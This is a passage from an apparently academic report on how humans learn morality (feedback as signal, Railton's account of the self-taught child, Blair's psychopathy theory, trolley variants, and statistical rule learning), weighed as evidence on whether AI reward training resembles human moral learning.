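In the first experiment, 39 people each responded to 24 single steps on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1). Thirty-six of them created at least one loop that gave a net reward, even by their own judgment of which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would accept. The six-step loop gave an average reward of 1.20. In later experiments, people trained learning algorithms and could teach the whole route to those that treated feedback as a signal. The algorithms that maximised reward mostly learned to stay on the path, collecting praise and biscuits without going into the house, and their trainers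 did not cut the rewards to stop them. Trainers also did better with the algorithms that treated feedback as a signal when the pictures showed preschool children instead of dogs.

Not everyone taught by signalling which steps were correct. Sixteen of the 39 people in the first experiment tended to reward any step onto the path, even a backward one, which fits neither hypothesis well. And by the time a dog had performed perfectly for seven days, trainers had cut their rewards so much that the total for the loop was no longer reliably above zero. They may have done this because the dog had already understood the message, or because they wanted to remove a bad incentive.

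In these experiments, people taught algorithms, so the results don't show how children interpret candy. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* provides some evidence about how people interpret punishment. It reports that they readily infer the message in a punishment and expect it to work equally well whether or not it leaves the offender worse off, provided it communicates the same thing. This doesn't establish whether two-year-olds treat a scolding the same way.

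If they do, they can learn much more from each scolding. Ho and colleagues model a signal-reading learner with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each rule the teacher might have in mind:

*P*(rule | feedback) ∝ *P*(feedback | rule) × *P*(rule)

For example, a boy whose mother scolds him for a noisy shove might think her rule is equally likely to be "don't hurt people" or "don't make a noise". She would have scolded him with probability 0.9 under either rule, so he can't tell from the scolding which is right. Then he bangs a drum and she lets him. She had a 0.9 probability of allowing this if her rule is about hurting and 0.1 if it is about noise, so the probability that it is about hurting rises from 0.5 to 0.9. He can now work out that pinching someone quietly is forbidden, although nobody has ever punished him for pinching. A model-free learner with the same history has a negative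 value for shoving and no value for pinching.

Noise in this example is a reward correlate, and the boy gets past it to the harm by reading the scolding as a message. This helps the parity reply because it explains how someone taught largely through praise and blame could come to respond to the reason behind them. It may also explain why the cubes reduced toddlers' helping, since a child who hears "For this, you get a cube" learns that helping is paid work, rather than that she did well, as she would from praise.

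This has two limits. First, the boy has found out what his mother wants, but he could know that without thinking that hurting people is wrong. Second, human feedback isn't necessarily a message to the system that receives it, and the standard tuning of a language model includes no step for working out what the raters meant. A machine can be designed to do this, though, as the learners that did best in these experiments were.

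### Railton's account of the self-taught child

A child who treats her parents' praise as information must already trust them. Railton treats this trust as one of two starting points of moral development. The other is curiosity, by which he means that infants notice patterns, form expectations, and feel uncomfortable when an expectation fails, even if the failure doesn't affect their interests. They then pay more attention instead of expecting less.

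Railton argues that trust has to come before any evidence for it. An infant can only check whether her eyes are reliable by using her senses, so if she waited for proof, she would never learn anything. Likewise, a baby who refused to rely on anyone until they had proved reliable would miss the experiences that could show her whom to trust. Railton compares this initial trust to making a cooperative first move in a game and then adjusting to what the other player does.

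From there, on Railton's account, the need to predict drives most of the infant's development. The most important things in an infant's surroundings are people, and she can't predict people without representing what they want and believe. By nine months infants can recognise others' goals from their behaviour. At first they may use their own minds as a guide, but that leads to mistakes whenever others want something different, so they come to represent other people's mental states separately from their own. Railton compares this to the way animals build maps of a place that don't depend on where they are standing. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) describes rats that, while resting, mentally construct short cuts they have never taken through a maze.

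A child with a similar map of her social world can see that a shove is bad for whoever is shoved. *Moral Learning* lists impartiality, independence from special authority, and a direct concern with harm and benefit among the features of a moral point of view. It holds that general learning processes can produce all of them without an innate moral faculty. The children who reject a teacher's permission to hit, and explain that hitting hurts, come close to this description.

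Some developmental evidence supports the idea that children's moral judgment and their understanding of other people's minds develop together. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, tested 70 American children between two and a half and four years old three times in a year. Children who more firmly judged moral transgressions wrong regardless of authority understood other people's minds better six months later. This is a correlation, however, and it suggests that moral judgment may help children understand minds as well as the other way round.

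Railton has to explain why children who understand other people would also want to treat them well, since knowing what upsets a playmate is just as useful to a bully. He answers that infants are cooperative by default. They tend to return care, help strangers with failed tasks, and share what they have earned with a partner, all without encouragement. He argues that people have to cooperate to learn from each other, so this disposition belongs to human intelligence as much as perception and memory do. That explains why the disposition is useful, but not how an individual child gets it. If children have it from the start, they teach themselves morality only in the sense that adults don't have to instruct them. *Moral Learning* accepts that every learner depends on some structure it did not learn.

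Railton's account also changes what the parity reply should compare. In his account, infants learn mostly from errors in predicting what people will do, and less from praise and punishment. A language model likewise learns most of what it knows about people by predicting text, before anyone rewards it. Children and language models may be more alike at that stage than during the later reward training, which is what the objection is about.

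### The four questions about children

Material rewards did not motivate toddlers to help, and they did not need immediate praise. Another person's relief could plausibly have rewarded them, but only if they already cared about that person. Of the possible rewards, only approval during the child's first year could have produced that concern from something nonmoral, and none of these studies measured such approval.

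A stored value alone does not explain well why children accept a teacher's permission in one case and refuse it in another, or why the cubes had the effect they did. It does fit the four-year-olds who refused permission for everything. Children who read a scolding as a message, or who build the map of other people that Railton describes, are learning in a way that can represent reasons.

Children seem to bring curiosity, trust and some readiness to cooperate to this learning. After the ManyBabies result, there is much less reason to think they are also born able to tell good behaviour from bad. The parity reply faces a serious problem if the readiness to cooperate is both inborn and essential, because a system that began without it would not be in a child's position even if it received the same praise and blame.

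When an experimenter stopped rewarding them for helping, most toddlers still helped at least some of the time. In most studies, three-year-olds still said hitting was wrong when a teacher in a story permitted it. In both cases there was a reason for the response but no reward for it. However, the children gave up nothing by condemning the hitting. Sharing that requires giving something up is a harder test, and in that test an earlier reward for sharing equally made three-year-olds less generous.

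## Psychopathy and learning from other people's distress

Blair proposed that children find other people's distress unpleasant and so learn not to cause it. If so, adults who respond weakly to distress should have learned morality badly. Blair tested this prediction on people with psychopathy, a developmental disorder that combines reduced guilt, empathy and attachment with impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Assessors usually diagnose it with a checklist of 20 traits, each scored up to 2 points. The usual threshold is 30 out of 40, though some European studies use 25.

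### How distress could teach morality

Blair's first version of the theory, in the 1990s, started from the observation that in some social animals, an attacker holds back when its opponent shows submission. He suggested that signs of distress have a similar effect on humans, that children need this reaction to tell moral wrongs from broken conventions, and that psychopaths may lack it.

Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, built the idea into a theory of learning with four steps.

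1. Healthy people are predisposed to find the fear and sadness of others unpleasant.
2. When a child hurts someone, the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that links things and acts to reward and punishment, connects the act with the victim's distress.
3. When the child next considers such an act, the amygdala signals the expected distress to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. That region represents it as a bad outcome, which steers the child away.
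4. Hitting makes a victim cry whether or not a rule forbids it, so it continues to seem wrong when an authority permits it. Talking in class has no such association, so it seems wrong only while the rule stands.

*Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* summarises the later version of Blair's theory, which also starts from an unlearned dislike of other people's distress. It covers only morality about harming others. Blair thinks condemnation based on disgust may depend on other brain systems, which could be intact in psychopathy.

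Psychopathy could interfere with either step, and Blair believes it affects both. On the first, Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* describes a 1997 experiment by Blair and colleagues with 18 psychopathic prisoners. Pictures of crying faces raised the prisoners' skin conductance less than other men's, but pictures of a snake or a shark's mouth affected both groups alike. On the second, Blair cites evidence that psychopaths are slow to learn that a cue predicts something unpleasant, even when it happens to them.

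The update rule from the start of the report shows why the difference matters. Suppose a typical child feels a victim's distress as a punishment of −1 and has a learning rate of 0.3. A second child feels it as only −0.2, and a third feels it fully but has a learning rate of 0.03. The table shows the value each child assigns to hitting.

| Child | After 10 blows | After 100 blows |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | −0.97 | −1.00 |
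| Weak response to distress | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| Slow learning | −0.26 | −0.95 |

After ten blows, the second and third children look much alike. More experience brings the slow learner close to normal but doesn't help the child who barely minds the crying. That child learns well, but from a signal that is too weak. If psychopathy is like this, it shows that moral learning depends on having the right reward function, and the learning process in psychopathy may be fine.

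### Would it be all right if the rules allowed it?

In 1995 Blair gave psychopathic offenders a test that developmental psychologists use with children, in which participants judge whether an act would still be wrong if an authority permitted it. The psychopaths were less likely than other offenders to distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. But the study included only ten psychopaths, all white men in a secure treatment facility, and Sackris points out that only six of them failed to make the distinction.

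The men with psychopathy whom Blair tested tended to say that hitting and talking in class were both wrong even if an authority allowed them. This was unexpected, because if they had never learned to associate hitting with distress, they should have accepted it once it was allowed, as they would talking in class. Blair's explanation was that the men hoped for release and wanted to show how seriously they took rules. The four-year-olds whom Yucel and colleagues tested also rejected permission to break conventions about as often as permission to cause harm, so this pattern alone doesn't indicate psychopathy.

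In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which, so that they would gain nothing by condemning every act. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

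Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that this changed the question. Blair's participants had to say what they thought, while Aharoni's could succeed by predicting what most people think. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without sharing its views. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if participants were working out how other people use moral words. Participants also knew that exactly half the acts belonged in each category, which made the task easier. Although the total psychopathy score did not predict performance, offenders with higher scores on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, did somewhat worse.

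Levy's objection shows that the forced-choice result is weaker evidence of moral understanding than it first appears. But it doesn't strengthen the 1995 result, which still depends on six men whose answers were the opposite of what the theory predicted.

Later research has mostly found no large deficit in psychopaths' moral judgment. Sackris cites a 2020 systematic review by Larsen and colleagues, covering 25 years of studies, which concluded that psychopaths are about as capable of moral judgment as controls. He also writes that attempts to replicate the 1995 finding have failed "without exception". That is too strong, because one of the studies he lists is the 1997 experiment on skin conductance, which by his own description was about something else. Levy calls the later support for the 1995 finding partial. In a study of young people, those high in psychopathy could identify moral wrongs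 but could not reliably use independence from authority to do so.

Brain scans have not established whether amygdala activity is reduced in psychopathy. A 2022 analysis of 25 imaging studies found no reduction, though an earlier analysis that included 16 of the same publications had found one. Blair's psychological theory could still be correct without a reduction, because children might learn from other people's distress through some other part of the brain.

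Sackris argues more generally that moral judgments have no brain system of their own, so psychopathy can't disable moral judgment while leaving other judgment intact. This argument works against anyone who posits a moral faculty, but Blair's theory doesn't need one. A general learning system that receives no signal from other people's distress would learn badly about harm and normally about everything else.

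### Learning not to respond

Passive avoidance tasks test the second step of the theory more directly. A participant sees a series of numbers and decides whether to press a button for each. Pressing wins points for some numbers and loses points for others, and the participant can learn which only by trial and error. Pressing for a losing number is a passive avoidance error, since the participant should have learned not to press.

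Earlier studies had found that psychopathic offenders made more of these errors than other offenders. De Brito, Viding and colleagues (2013), in *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, gave the task to 17 violent offenders with psychopathy, 28 violent offenders who had antisocial personality disorder without psychopathy, and 21 men with no criminal record. Four of the eight numbers in the task carried a loss of between 1 and 2,000 points. The offenders tended to make more errors than the men with no criminal record, but the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). The psychopathic offenders did no worse than the other offenders. If difficulty in learning from punishment is common among violent men, it can't explain what is distinctive about psychopathy.

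According to *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, poor passive avoidance appears mainly in psychopaths with little anxiety. Studying anxious and unanxious men as one group could therefore hide the deficit.

A learner can also reach a normal score while learning in an unusual way. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* (Oba, Katahira and Ohira, 2019) compared 21 students high in psychopathic traits with 22 low in them over 240 rounds, each with 10 yen to win or lose. The two groups made similar numbers of errors, but when the researchers fitted reinforcement-learning models to the choices, the high group had a lower learning rate after escaping a loss.

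For example, suppose a student expects that not pressing for a certain picture is worth −0.5. She doesn't press, and loses nothing. This is better than she expected, so the prediction error is positive: 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of not pressing rises to −0.35, but with a rate of 0.1 it rises only to −0.45. A student with the lower rate therefore learns less from holding back successfully. If the same held for harm, a boy with a low learning rate who stopped himself from shoving a playmate would learn little from seeing that the playmate didn't cry.

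Different psychopathic traits may go with different learning problems. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment by Atanassova and colleagues in which 108 adults from the general population learned from money, from rewards chosen to suit them, and from painful shocks. Callous people learned less from the shocks but more from the personalized rewards. Manipulative people showed nearly the opposite pattern. People with antisocial traits expected the rules of the task to keep changing, so they could learn little from any single outcome.

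All three experiments have a serious limitation as tests of Blair's theory, because his central claim is about learning from somebody else's suffering. In these experiments the participant always received the punishment, which was pain or a loss of points or money. A better test would follow the experiments in which healthy adults learned to spare a stranger from shocks. If offenders with psychopathy learned normally to avoid their own shocks but not a stranger's, that would point to a weak response to distress. If they did badly at both, that would point to slow learning.

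### Knowing, caring and learning

Blair's theory links learning from punishment, knowing what is wrong, and caring about it. A person might have some of these abilities without the others, and what psychopathy implies about learning from distress depends on which ones are missing.

| What people who learn poorly from distress turn out to be like | What follows about learning from distress |
|---|---|
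| They can't tell moral wrongs from other wrongs | It is probably necessary for human moral knowledge, unless some other deficit explains the failure |
| They know what is wrong but don't care | Knowledge has another source, but caring may depend on it |
| They know and care | It is unnecessary for either |

A fourth possibility is that some people learn normally from punishment and still don't care about victims, which would show that learning from punishment is not enough to make someone care. The manipulative people in Atanassova's experiment learned well from painful shocks, but this is only weak evidence, because they were healthy volunteers and nobody measured how they treated others.

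The second row of the table fits the evidence best. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students read dilemmas and said whether it was acceptable to do some harm for a greater good and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, predicted more willingness to do the harm but did not predict whether students called it acceptable. Students might not act as they say they would, but this pattern is what one would expect of people who know the standard and give it less weight.

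The separation is not complete, though. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which some American online workers judged whether they personally found an act acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. They may therefore lack some knowledge, particularly where a person has to imagine how a victim feels. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected judgments about frightening people more than judgments about injuring them. A person can learn from a book that breaking an arm is wrong, but it is harder to judge how bad a threat is without some sense of what fear is like.

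Levy thinks many psychopaths know the rules without believing them. He compares them to the amoralist of older moral philosophy, who uses words like "wrong" to mean only "what people call wrong". Like Semler's Aleks, such a person detects that an act would hurt someone but does not treat that as a reason not to do it. This leaves open whether treating harm as a reason requires feeling.

None of these outcomes could show that people can become moral without any reward learning. People with psychopathy grow up with praise, scolding and treats, and the callous adults in Atanassova's experiment learned from rewards better than most. They may lack one source of punishment. A psychopath who knows that hitting is wrong might have learned it from being told, or from approval for the right answer. Psychopathy therefore can't help defenders of the parity reply prove that reward is indispensable to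 human morality, or help critics prove that it is irrelevant.

Psychopathy bears on what the reward has to be. Blair reports that psychopaths are less affected by how their parents raise them. If that is because a victim's distress does not trouble them, the same scoldings and playground fights leave one child concerned for others and another not. A similar history of praise and blame would then be weak evidence that two learners have similar moral sensitivity, whether they are two children or a child and a machine.

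### Attention and impulse control

These findings might have little to do with distress. Railton cites research finding that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, for themselves as well as for others. They also have trouble sticking to plans and relationships that would benefit them. If psychopaths learn poorly in general, they would learn poorly about morality too, and this would not show that moral learning depends on other people's distress.

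Oba and colleagues outline a more precise version, the response modulation hypothesis, from the psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues. According to this hypothesis, psychopaths who are concentrating on a goal fail to notice signs that they should stop. For example, a mugger intent on a wallet would miss the fear on the owner's face, even if noticing it would have bothered him.

De Brito and colleagues' other results partly support the idea that the offenders had a general problem. Both the psychopathic and the non-psychopathic offenders had weaker verbal working memory than the non-offenders. When a choice that had usually won began to lose instead, the non-psychopathic offenders made 10.5 errors on average before adjusting, against 4.3 for the non-offenders. The psychopathic offenders made 8.1, but their difference from the non-offenders was not significant. Simple impulsiveness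 doesn't fit the results, because in a gambling task the offenders took longer than the non-offenders to decide and still chose worse.

Blair replies that psychopaths show problems of executive function (the control of thought and action) only when the task involves emotion, and that children with autism, who often have marked executive problems, can still distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. The first claim is hard to reconcile with De Brito's finding on working memory, since repeating digits backwards involves no obvious emotion. But that deficit also appeared in offenders without psychopathy, so it may be associated with a violent life rather than with psychopathy. The skin-conductance result is harder to explain on the attention theory. A man who was not attending to the pictures should have reacted weakly to both the shark and the crying face, unless pictures of sharks catch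 attention better.

A better experiment would direct participants' attention to the victim. If psychopaths then reacted to distress and learned from it as other people do, attention would be the main problem. If they looked at a crying face and still learned nothing, Blair's explanation would be much stronger.

### The four questions about psychopathy

In Blair's theory, the punishment is a victim's fear or sadness, but the learning experiments used points, money and the participant's own pain. These tasks have therefore not yet shown that people with psychopathy have the impairment Blair proposed, in learning from other people's distress.

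In Blair's account, people learn more than a stored value for an act. The amygdala supplies an expectation, and the prefrontal cortex represents the coming distress as an outcome, so a person could in principle respond when that outcome changes. Blair's evidence doesn't show whether people predict the distress or react to an act that has become unpleasant.

The learner's inherited traits seem to matter a great deal. Blair cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for 67% of the variation in callous and unemotional traits at the age of seven. He doubts that abuse or neglect is the basic cause of psychopathy, because these tend to make the amygdala more responsive to threat, whereas he finds it less responsive in psychopathy.

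A person who could gain by hurting someone has a reward for doing it and a moral reason not to. Blair notes that psychopaths are unusually likely to use violence to get what they want, as in a mugging, and not only in anger. Many can say that mugging is wrong, so asking them about it is a poor way to find out whether the victim's fear would stop them.

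## Trolley variants and learned rules that past reward does not explain

Railton devised a case in which most of his students think it would be wrong to beckon to someone. Beckoning rarely hurts anybody, so few people can have learned from punishment or a victim's distress that it is bad. Cases like this therefore test how much of moral judgment reward learning can explain.

### Beckoning and waving

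Railton presented a series of trolley cases to his ethics classes at the University of Michigan. Students answered anonymously on keypads and then saw how the class had voted. He calls the results only suggestive because these were not controlled experiments. For example, seeing several cases in one session may have encouraged students to give consistent answers. The students gave the usual answers to the standard cases. About 80% said one should divert the trolley onto the side track, and about 75% said one should not push the man off the footbridge.

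In Beckon, you are some way from the track and cannot reach a switch. A large man stands on the far side of the track, facing you, and a signal box blocks his view of the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step onto the track. The trolley will kill him, and his body will stop it before it reaches the five workers. Between 60% and 70% of students said one should not beckon.

In Wave, you are further down the track, and the five workers are facing you with their backs to the trolley. A wall blocks them on one side, but there is space on the other. If you wave them towards the space, they will step clear. A sixth worker, standing beside the track, will also see you wave and step the same way, onto the track, where the trolley will kill him. Between 70% and 90% of students said one should wave.

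Joshua Greene later argued that people resist pushing the man because it applies muscular force to him, and Cushman argues that they resist because pushing has a negative stored value. Neither explanation applies to Beckon, where the victim is far away and nobody touches him. A stored value for the gesture can't explain the response to Beckon either, since students approve of an almost identical gesture in Wave.

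Railton also looked for a case in which people accept bodily force. In Bus, you and a large man are getting off a crowded bus in a city where terrorists have been bombing buses. A bomber runs at the closing doors. If you push the large man onto the bomber, both will fall to the pavement and the bomb will kill them, but the doors will protect you and the passengers. If you step off, the bomber will get in and kill five passengers. Most students said you should push the man.

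The figures in the table come from the most recent classes Railton had polled by 2016, and 33 to 45 students answered each question. The last column shows how many would trust a roommate less after learning that the roommate had done the act.

| Case | Bodily force on the victim? | Victim's body needed for the rescue? | Should do it | Would trust the person less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% |
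| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% |
| Loop | No | Yes | 90% | Similar to Switch |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% |
| Beckon | No | Yes | 42% | 79% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% |

In these classes, 58% of 38 students opposed beckoning, a majority small enough to be due to chance. The gap between the 42% who approved of beckoning and the 87% who approved of waving is much too large to be due to chance. Railton found the same pattern year after year.

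### Using a man as a means

An obvious explanation is that beckoning uses the man to save the five. In Beckon the five will die unless his body stops the trolley. In Wave the sixth worker's death doesn't help the others, who would be just as safe if he stayed where he was. The same distinction separates pushing the man off the footbridge from flipping the switch.

The Loop case counts against this explanation. In it, the side track curves back and rejoins the main line just before the five workers. A large worker is standing on the loop, and his body would stop a diverted trolley before it reached them. Diverting the trolley therefore relies on his body as much as pushing the man off the bridge relies on that man's, yet about 80% of Railton's students typically say one should divert it.

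Loop is also a problem for the reward-learning accounts of why using someone seems worse than harming them as a side effect. Cushman holds that people have learned to avoid the subgoal of harming a person, and sending the trolley round the loop seems to involve that subgoal. On Crockett's pruning account, Loop should seem worse than the ordinary side track because the rescue requires the death, but students approved of the two cases about equally.

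A more specific rule fits better, one that forbids using someone by acting on him, whether you push him or lure him. The rule does not cover Loop, where you act on the trolley and the victim stays where he was. It also fits people's harsher judgment of Crockett's trapdoor, which drops the man into the trolley's path.

Bus is the exception, because most students approve of the push. But Bus differs from the other cases in many ways, as Railton admits. For instance, the bombers threaten the whole city, which makes the push look more like collective self-defence. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, suggests that the push may still provoke the usual bad feeling, but that the circumstances make it easy to override. The polls are therefore evidence that neither bodily force nor using someone as a means fully explains the students' judgments, but they don't rule out this narrower rule.

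### What kind of person would do this?

Railton's own explanation is that people judge an act partly by asking what kind of person would do it. Each year, 70% to 80% of his students say they would have less trust in a roommate who had pushed the victim. Their answers about Beckon are almost identical, but most say their trust would not change after Switch, Loop or Wave. He also asked what they would expect to feel if they had to face the victim's family. They expected guilt after diverting the trolley or waving, but after pushing or beckoning they expected shame and little or no understanding from the family.

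Railton infers that people learn general causal models of how others think and feel, and use them to simulate what an act would be like and how it would look. In Beckon, the agent has to gain a stranger's trust and use it to kill him. When Railton asked students which potential victims seemed closest as they pictured the scene, 65% named the single victim in Beckon and 58% in Footbridge, but only 28% in Switch and 16% in Wave.

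Some students apparently approved of pushing the man off the footbridge but still distrusted a person who did it. In the classes in the table, 41% thought one should push him, but 78% would trust a person less for doing so and nobody would trust the person more. The distrust may have been justified, since Railton cites several studies in which people more willing to push scored higher for psychopathy or lower for empathy and altruism.

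It is less clear that distrust produces the verdict. A trained aversion to pushing might itself cause the distrust, if people who feel it assume that anyone who pushes must lack it. Railton cites a 2013 study by Uhlmann and colleagues in which assumptions about personality mediated judgments of such dilemmas, but this statistical pattern can't establish whether the assumptions or the judgments came first. Varying the pusher's character directly would help. If people objected less to a push by someone they knew to be gentle and horrified by it, their view of the person would be affecting their view of the act.

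Railton also argues that a mere habit should fade. He flips the light switch on his way down to the cellar even when he is going there to replace the bulb, but he would eventually stop if the light stayed broken for weeks. Philosophers have thought about the footbridge case for decades, and pushing still seems worse to them than switching the trolley to another track. The comparison is weak because flipping the switch of a broken light brings no reward, whereas pushing people still hurts them. Apart from imagined cases, nothing in a philosopher's life contradicts the stored value of pushing. People can sometimes override the feeling, though. By the end of one term, 56% of 54 students said one should push.

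If people are judging the agent's character, their verdicts should change when there is no agent to judge. Railton asked students whether engineers should program self-driving cars to swerve to avoid five pedestrians. 82% said yes if the car would kill one pedestrian on a side path, but only 38% if it would kill its own passenger. He then asked whose viewpoint they had taken, and two-thirds had pictured themselves in the car. After they saw that result, 57% accepted the passenger's death, and a week later 63% did. This fits his account, but self-interest would also explain it, because students who had imagined themselves as the passenger had a selfish reason to say no, and the question about viewpoint drew their attention to it.

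### Learning a rule from a few examples

People also have to learn what a moral rule covers. A rule about poison might forbid only poisoning someone, or it might also forbid withholding the antidote. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that people work this out by a kind of statistical inference, without needing an emotional reaction or an inborn moral grammar.

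*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants received examples of people breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. Participants then counted similar acts as violations, but they counted failing to prevent such an outcome as a violation only when the examples included omissions.

The proposed explanation is the size principle, which May (2023) illustrates with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random, and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided one is the most likely, because a bigger die would probably have produced a higher number.

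The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a narrow rule covers 4 cases, all of them acts, and a broad rule covers those 4 and another 6 in which someone lets the same harm happen. If examples come at random from the cases the rule covers, any particular act has a probability of 1/4 of coming up under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the broad one. Three examples, all of them acts, fit both rules but favour the narrow one:

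*P*(examples | narrow) / *P*(examples | broad) = (1/4)³ / (1/10)³ = (10/4)³ ≈ 15.6

A learner who began with no preference between the rules should now be about 94% sure of the narrow one. If the next example is an omission, she has to give it up, because the narrow rule doesn't cover omissions.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred that a rule was about acts from a single intentional violation. On its own, one example favors an act-based rule by only 2.5 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people expect new rules to be about acts because most of the rules they have learned are, rather than because of an innate bias. If that expectation starts at 4 to 1 (a figure chosen for illustration), one example raises the odds to 10 to 1.

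This calculation does not involve reward. A model-free learner learns nothing from punishments that never happen, but a statistical learner treats their absence as evidence. The more violations she sees without an omission among them, the more confident she becomes that the rule allows omissions.

But the inference depends on how the examples arise. Parents may comment on acts simply because acts are easier to notice. If they would mention only the 4 acts whichever rule they had in mind, each example would have a probability of 1/4 under both rules, and no number of examples would favour either.

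The size principle might also explain why people judge intended harm worse than foreseen harm. May contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with making him cry as a side effect of setting off the fire alarm. People foresee the harms they intend and some they don't, so a child who hears only about intended harms should infer the narrower rule, which forbids only intended harm. This explanation does not require intended harm to have had worse consequences, one of the unsupported assumptions Ayars found in Cushman's theory. But Ayars also points out that children get in trouble for foreseen harms, which counts against both explanations. May adds that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, are omissions or side effects. A rule against intended killing also cannot explain why students approve of diverting the trolley in Loop.

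In *Rational rules*, Nichols extends the statistical approach to other features of morality. May describes how it explains why some rules seem to hold everywhere and others only locally. A child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, and then sees films in which people call it a summer month, can conclude that both are right for their own part of the world. People also disagree about marrying cousins, but hardly anyone disagrees about stealing, so a child has grounds to treat the rule against stealing as universal. Blair traced a similar distinction to victims' distress, but on Nichols's account a child could learn it from patterns of agreement.

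May objects to leaving reinforcement out altogether. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom explain the exceptions. Children may learn these partly by finding that nobody punishes white lies and that hearing one doesn't hurt much.

### Can learned intuitions mislead?

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that moral intuitions come from a flexible learning system rather than fixed emotional reflexes. He gives the example of a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury despite strong evidence. She drops her detached manner, speaks with feeling and wins.

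*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that sophisticated learning produces moral intuitions but denies that this makes them trustworthy. A philosopher who bases an argument on an intuition still has to give a reason for trusting that intuition.

Greene explains how a good learning system can produce bad intuitions. He once suspected that the reaction to the footbridge case was innate, but now thinks learning plays the main part. To learn well, a person needs representative examples and feedback that matches the values the learning should serve. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may be unprepared for ice fishing in Manitoba. Similarly, people learn about violence in a world where it nearly always does harm, but in the footbridge case they must judge an act of violence that does more good than harm. In disputes between groups, the feedback is often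 the problem, because a group may reward its members for sharing its prejudices. Greene imagines a prosecutor, even more perceptive than Railton's lawyer, who wins the conviction of an innocent man by playing on the jurors' racial fears.

Learning a causal model doesn't remove the difficulty. Greene accepts that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, but argues that people can't easily adjust those either. If the grammar of a language suddenly changed, sentences that followed the new rules would still sound wrong to its speakers, even if they knew the rules.

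Railton accepts that unrepresentative experience produces biased intuitions. His best reply is that people reacting to the footbridge case are also judging the pusher's character, and a lifetime of learning whom to trust has given them plenty of good examples to draw on. The studies of psychopathy suggest that their suspicion of the pusher is often accurate. Railton adds that people can correct a biased sample through new experience. Prejudice falls when members of different groups work together towards a common goal, and attitudes to gay people changed quickly once more of them lived openly.

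This reply defends the judgment of the person who pushes better than the judgment of the act. A callous man might push and save five people whom a kinder man would let die. Railton himself says that a pusher's undesirable character need not be a decisive reason to let five people die.

Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that people can gain ethical knowledge even from unreliable reactions. The argument uses an observation about defeaters, which are considerations that undermine the grounds for a belief. Knowing that a thought experiment reverses the usual effects of violence might be a defeater for the feeling that pushing is wrong.

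Rules learned by statistical inference face a separate objection. May notes that the evidence in Nichols's theory is mostly what parents or society call a violation, and that parents and society may be wrong. *Learning social rules* argues that it makes sense to read arbitrary rules narrowly, and even legal ones, but that people should test a moral rule against its purpose. Someone who has seen only poisoners condemned has statistical grounds for thinking that withholding an antidote is allowed. But if the rule exists to keep people alive, the victim's death counts against both poisoning and withholding the antidote. A learner can therefore reason well from her examples and still miss the moral reason behind them.

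### Observation and the parity reply

If Railton and Nichols are even partly right, people learn some of their morality by building a model from what they see others do and condemn. Reward for their own behaviour then explains less of human moral sensitivity than the parity reply assumes. That does not help the objection much, because language models also do much of their learning before anyone rewards them. May suggests that engineers could use the learning processes Nichols describes to teach AI moral rules. He adds that if AI systems failed to learn those rules under the same conditions as children, this might be evidence against Nichols's theory.

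Reward may still help give such a model its values. Knowing that someone is callous does not by itself make people dislike callousness. They may have learned to dislike it because trusting callous people tends to end badly, or they may care about the victims for other reasons. The polls and rule-learning experiments did not examine where that attitude comes from.

### The four questions about character and rules

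In the rule-learning experiments, participants learned the rules from examples of violations, and explaining how they did so does not require reward. Railton's polls recorded only judgments, so they can't show how students learned to distrust someone who beckons.

Nichols's learners infer the scope of a rule, and Railton's students, if he is right, simulate a person's motives. Both processes let people judge an act they have never been punished for, which a stored value for that act could not do.

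The participants already expected rules to be about acts, and Ayars and Nichols think they had learned that expectation from earlier examples too. Railton's students already had years of experience with people they could and couldn't trust.

None of these studies put a reward in conflict with a moral reason. The rule-learning experiments come closest, because their examples could suggest a narrower rule than the harm would justify.

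## Language models that prefer harm by omission

Cushman explained omission bias in people by arguing that values attach to acts but not to doing nothing. Language models also favour inaction in moral dilemmas, often more strongly than people do. This similarity would help the parity reply if it came from the same kind of learning, but the best evidence so far suggests that it doesn't.

### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

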